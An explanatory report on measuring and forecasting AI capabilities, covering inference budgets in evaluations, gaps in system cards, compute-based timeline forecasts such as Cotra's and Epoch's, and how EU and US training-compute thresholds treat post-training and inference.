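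METR describes another way to decide where to stop, using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person given the same money. In an invented example, a model and an engineer each try to speed up a program. The model does better with $1,000, they tie at $10,000, and the engineer does better above that, so the expenditure horizon is $10,000. An evaluator could stop a little past that point, because anyone with more to spend would get better results from a person. This method gives no stopping point if the model does better at every budget. It also fits misuse less well, because someone who wants to do harm may not be able to hire an expert.

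### What system cards report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are moving towards such curves but often leave out basic details. For the benchmarks they used, McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including system cards, launch posts and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 42 of them (69%) and no number of runs per task in 34. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card gave no token limit for HealthBench, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gave none for TerminalBench. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K2 Thinking did give details for HLE, with a limit of 96,000 thinking tokens and 120 steps, and eight runs per question.

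Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some results by effort level. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, according to Digital Applied (2026), while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every setting. Fable 5's lead grew from about 6 points at low effort to 25 at maximum, and a report with only one of those figures would not have shown how much the gap between the models depended on effort.

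Models don't always do best at their highest effort setting. Anthropic corrected the card two days after release to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". Testing only at maximum effort would have understated the model's ability on that benchmark. Effort labels are also a poor substitute for token budgets, because each developer decides what its labels mean.

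On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that its newer GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's higher score therefore didn't depend on longer runs. But run time also depends on the speed of the hardware and software, so these times don't show how much compute each model used.

### When scores are too high or large budgets don't matter

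A test can overstate ability if the model has seen its answers. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws discovered in the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on that version. Memorisation may not explain the whole 61-point difference, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, but the original score was a poor guide to performance on new problems.

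Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators try many prompts and scaffolds on the same questions and report the best score, they may pick one that happened to suit those questions. METR's guidelines recommend developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. A much higher score on the first set than on the second suggests overfitting. Reporting the best result from several settings of one benchmark creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

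Even an accurate high-budget score may be irrelevant to a particular risk. Someone with little money can't run a model for 100 million tokens on every target, so a low-budget score may better describe the threat they pose. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring performance at both low and high budgets, to show what many people could do as well as what a well-funded group could do.

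The difference between what a model can do and what users can afford to have it do shrinks as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. If that continues, a result that costs ten times someone's budget today will be affordable in 12 to 17 months. People may still be using the model by then, and if its weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it.

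## Whether forecasts and laws based on training compute have missed capability

The complaint that pretraining scaling laws miss capability can mean that the laws mispredicted loss, the quantity they were built to predict. It can also mean that a given amount of training compute now produces a more capable model than it used to, or that people who forecast AI progress from training compute left out post-training and inference.

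Pretraining scaling laws such as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predict a base model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, so a high score in a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning doesn't contradict them. There is strong evidence that models have become more capable for their training compute. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about a sixth of the compute. It is harder to tell whether forecasters overlooked these gains, because most compute-based forecasts include a term for better algorithms, and a broad enough term would cover post-training too.

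### Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate averaged several guesses, some based on the computing capacity of the human brain. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

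Those dates are still too far off to score, but the growth rates behind them can be checked. The forecast used effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data:

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's later estimate |
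|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) Compounded over five years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 grows to a factor of about 230. By 2025, effective compute had reached a level that it would not have reached until 2029 at Cotra's rates. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency term accounts for about three-quarters of the error, and physical compute for the rest.

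The low efficiency figure came mostly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. She also warned in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

This error had little to do with post-training. Epoch's figure of 3.0 measures how quickly pretraining became more efficient, based on how well models predict text, so gains from reasoning models are additional. Ho and Berg estimated that, on the benchmarks they studied, those gains were equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. At Cotra's assumed growth rate, a single tenfold gain equals 1.8 years of progress. That is a substantial omission, but less than half the four-year error from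 the growth rates.

Astral Codex Ten similarly concludes that the arrival of test-time compute in 2024 was probably not a major cause of the forecast's inaccuracy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected to the report, arguing that some new paradigm would make its calculation irrelevant and that nobody could express such a change as algorithmic progress. The essay doesn't count reasoning models as a change that large, but they showed that a smooth efficiency term can miss the timing of a jump.

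Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's, put the median date for human-level AI at 2043. John Crox reran it in 2025 and got about 2030. Epoch's faster growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, and the rest of the change came from Crox's estimate of how much AI research the models of 2024 could already automate. That estimate reflects post-training, since the systems Crox had in mind included o1.

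Cotra had moved her forecast for transformative AI to earlier dates well before reasoning models appeared. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that her median had moved from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on shorter tasks, and unexpectedly fast progress.

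### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, the "Direct Approach", relied even more heavily on the pretraining laws. Epoch used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to calculate how much compute a model would need before its writing became hard to tell from an expert's.

The reducible part of the loss measures how far a model's predictions are from those of a perfect predictor. It is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets when comparing the model's text with a person's, so if it halves, the judge needs twice as much text to be equally sure. On Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, halving it takes roughly 100 times the compute. Epoch guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as ideal ones. Its central guess was that a model would be transformative once a human judge needed around 20,000 tokens to tell its text from a person's, nearly four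 times the length of a typical scientific paper.

This calculation models an AI that imitates expert writing one token at a time, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and longer thinking. But Epoch AI called the result a "soft upper bound", because someone might find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating people. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a good candidate. To allow for this possibility, Epoch moved its estimates of the compute required towards 10^25 FLOP, so that a requirement of 10^32 would become 10^30. Epoch chose the size of this reduction by judgment and didn't derive it from any measured gain.

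Epoch, like Cotra, based its algorithmic progress term on computer vision. It started with a rate of about 2.5 times a year, then used a poll of its staff to adjust the rate for potentially transformative models, which lowered it to roughly 2 times a year. That is closer than Cotra's figure to the later estimate of 3 times a year.

When it launched in May 2023, the model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch then revised it several times, raising its estimates of algorithmic progress and of growth in spending. The last published version has a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 57% chance by 2030. Transformative AI didn't arrive by 2025, but that is no evidence against a model that gave it only a 10% chance. Epoch said that the output extrapolated trends and was not its considered view.

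A forecast based on pretraining loss, with no explicit account of post-training, gave a median date that many forecasters now consider early or about right. Leaving out post-training therefore doesn't necessarily make a compute-based forecast too late. This doesn't show that the method is reliable, because the forecast's range ran from 2025 to 2084, and an underestimate of the compute required could have offset an underestimate of algorithmic progress.

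### What an efficiency term can absorb

Epoch AI treats reasoning training as an algorithmic innovation because o1 improved on GPT-4o without much more training compute. By that definition, a forecast that includes a term for algorithmic efficiency can already account for it. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If jumps of that size came every two years and replaced other progress, a constant growth rate would match the total gain over a decade fairly well, although it would be wrong about any particular year.

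*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes this accounting. The essay estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra assumed. The essay counts better data, longer context windows and reasoning training separately. If that is right, Cotra's figure was reasonable for the core learning method, and the forecast went wrong by leaving out other software improvements.

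As a rough check, the essay compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. The essay suggests one plausible, unmeasured breakdown of that reduction, with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software optimisation and 8 from better data. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or nearly a doubling every year. In this breakdown, better data contributes more than better learning algorithms.

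An efficiency term also leaves out the recurring cost of inference. Forecasts that use one might still be accurate about when an ability first appears, but they would be too early about when companies will use it widely.

### Forecasting the gains directly

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to try to forecast how the compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements grows over time. It wanted to help risk assessors judge models with public or stolen weights, which other people can keep improving. SaferAI produced only very rough estimates and concluded that forecasters needed new experiments, particularly on how well different enhancements combine. The estimates leave little to check against the record, and the lack of data SaferAI identified is still a problem.

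A May 2025 forecast by Josh You of Epoch AI is easier to check. Josh You cited Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning (RL) took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest complete training runs exceeded 10^26, more than 100 times as much. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. If developers kept up that pace, RL compute would catch up with the largest runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, which Josh You put at about 4 times a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

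RL compute seems to have caught up at least as fast as You expected, judging by xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4. The predicted fall to 4 times a year remains unconfirmed because there have been no public figures for RL compute since then.

No slowdown in capabilities has appeared so far. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its capabilities index, almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models. Some forecasters who expected slower progress have changed their minds. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* replaces an earlier prediction that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025 with a prediction that it will be considerably faster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an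 AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

You had allowed for this outcome, suggesting that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case it could continue after compute growth slowed. The results for 2025 fit that possibility. Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen plausible arguments for a much larger jump from scaling up RL. If huge increases in RL compute brought only a moderate speed-up, ending them should also have a moderate effect.

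### What the November 2026 update rests on

The AI Futures Project's forecasts still use effective compute, but they no longer use brains or loss to estimate how much is needed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes three ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, based on METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift (how much faster software engineers work with AI).

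The authors prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates imply an Automated Coder in May 2028.

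The engineers use finished products, so this calculation includes the gains from post-training, scaffolds and long thinking without anyone having to estimate each one separately. But the measurements of uplift are weak. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's employees that gave an average of 4.

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think that, barring a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

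Their largest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

They then used several methods to project the date:

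| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

These methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. Several depend on data from the same company, and the simulations in the first row were selected to match METR's figure.

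That figure is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

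The forecast depends heavily on the choice between 1.9 and 1.4. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, an overall rate of 2 gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, in line with Lifland and colleagues' figure. An overall rate of 1.4 gives only 1.3. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also treats it as important. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast was more than three decades away.

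None of this measures what post-training contributes. The update is evidence that earlier forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but only weak evidence that they did so because they left out reinforcement learning or inference compute.

### Training compute in the law

A compute threshold written into law usually stays in force for years, whereas forecasters can revise their models within months. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents.

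Under the act's preamble, the total includes all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning (RL) fits that description, although the preamble doesn't name it. The total therefore includes the compute used to generate attempts during RL, even though that is technically inference, but not the compute used to answer customers.

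As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Below that threshold, a company can change a model's abilities considerably without taking on a provider's duties.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and is more explicit about what counts toward it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, used the same 10^26 threshold and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Later amendments brought it close to California's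 law. None of these laws counts the compute that customers use after release.

The compute totals in the European and Californian laws include post-training, whether or not the pretraining scaling laws account for it. But these totals can't reflect how much more a unit of compute may achieve in one stage of training than in another.

### A weaker model above the line

Epoch AI estimates that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that R1's reinforcement learning added 6 × 10^23. The total of 3.6 × 10^24 is about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, is above it.

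| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | no | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.6 × 10^24 | no | 140 |

The presumption would apply to GPT-4, the weakest of the three models, but not to V3 or R1. R1's benchmark scores were very similar to o1's. V3 outscored GPT-4 even before the reasoning training that produced R1, so better data and more efficient pretraining can also keep a capable model under the threshold.

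R1 also shows how the rule on modified models could work. If another company had applied R1's reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, the modification would have used about 20% of the original compute, which is below the rule's one-third threshold. Yet this training raised the index score by nearly seven points, or about six months of progress at the recent pace.

A more extreme case is Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, developed from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Ultra's reinforcement learning took about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the original pretraining compute, and its benchmark scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1. Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on reasoning generated by R1, so its abilities also depended on the compute another company used to develop R1. Counting only the compute Nvidia used for its own modifications would miss most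 of the compute behind those abilities.

### Inference and the case for a first filter

Ord objects that the thresholds ignore inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord suggests a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with more compute than either threshold.

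A 10,000-fold increase would be far too expensive for most uses. Forethought points out that this may not matter for safety, since someone could pay for it on just a few important tasks. The stronger limit is that many methods stop improving long before they reach such a budget, as Ord acknowledges. MIRI's later work also found that a weak model can't catch up with the best one just by using more tokens. The example therefore shows how far the gap could grow if inference scaling continued, not what any given model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do today.

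If the threshold also counted inference compute, the same model could be below it for one customer and above it for another, because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on who is using the model and for what. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for training compute and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of large inference budgets. Regulators would then have to decide which models those are, and the rule would be less clear.

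Ord also considers developers using the extra inference during training, for example to generate data for the next model. The EU's total would include that compute. But Ord notes that the act requires oversight only when the developer deploys the model, so a company could build a much more capable system for its own use before outsiders knew about it.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they were never meant to measure danger precisely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is useful as an initial filter, because developers can estimate it before training begins, it is easy to calculate, and it excludes the great majority of models. Regulators can then require tests of the remaining models and base any safeguards on the results. By this reasoning, including an obsolete model such as GPT-4 does little harm, because the tests would show that it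 is no longer near the frontier.

This defence works better for models wrongly included than for models wrongly left out, since a model below the threshold may never be tested. The problem also grows with time. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, Ho's central estimate with post-training included, the same drop takes about a year. A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering the largest developers' newest models while models below it gain the abilities that worried regulators.

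Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, autonomy and access to tools. Lowering the threshold would cover more efficient models like R1, but it would also cover many harmless ones as training budgets grow. Designation avoids that problem, but someone has to notice the model and test it first. The AI Security Institute found that some abilities appear only after tens of millions of tokens, so those tests also need large inference budgets.
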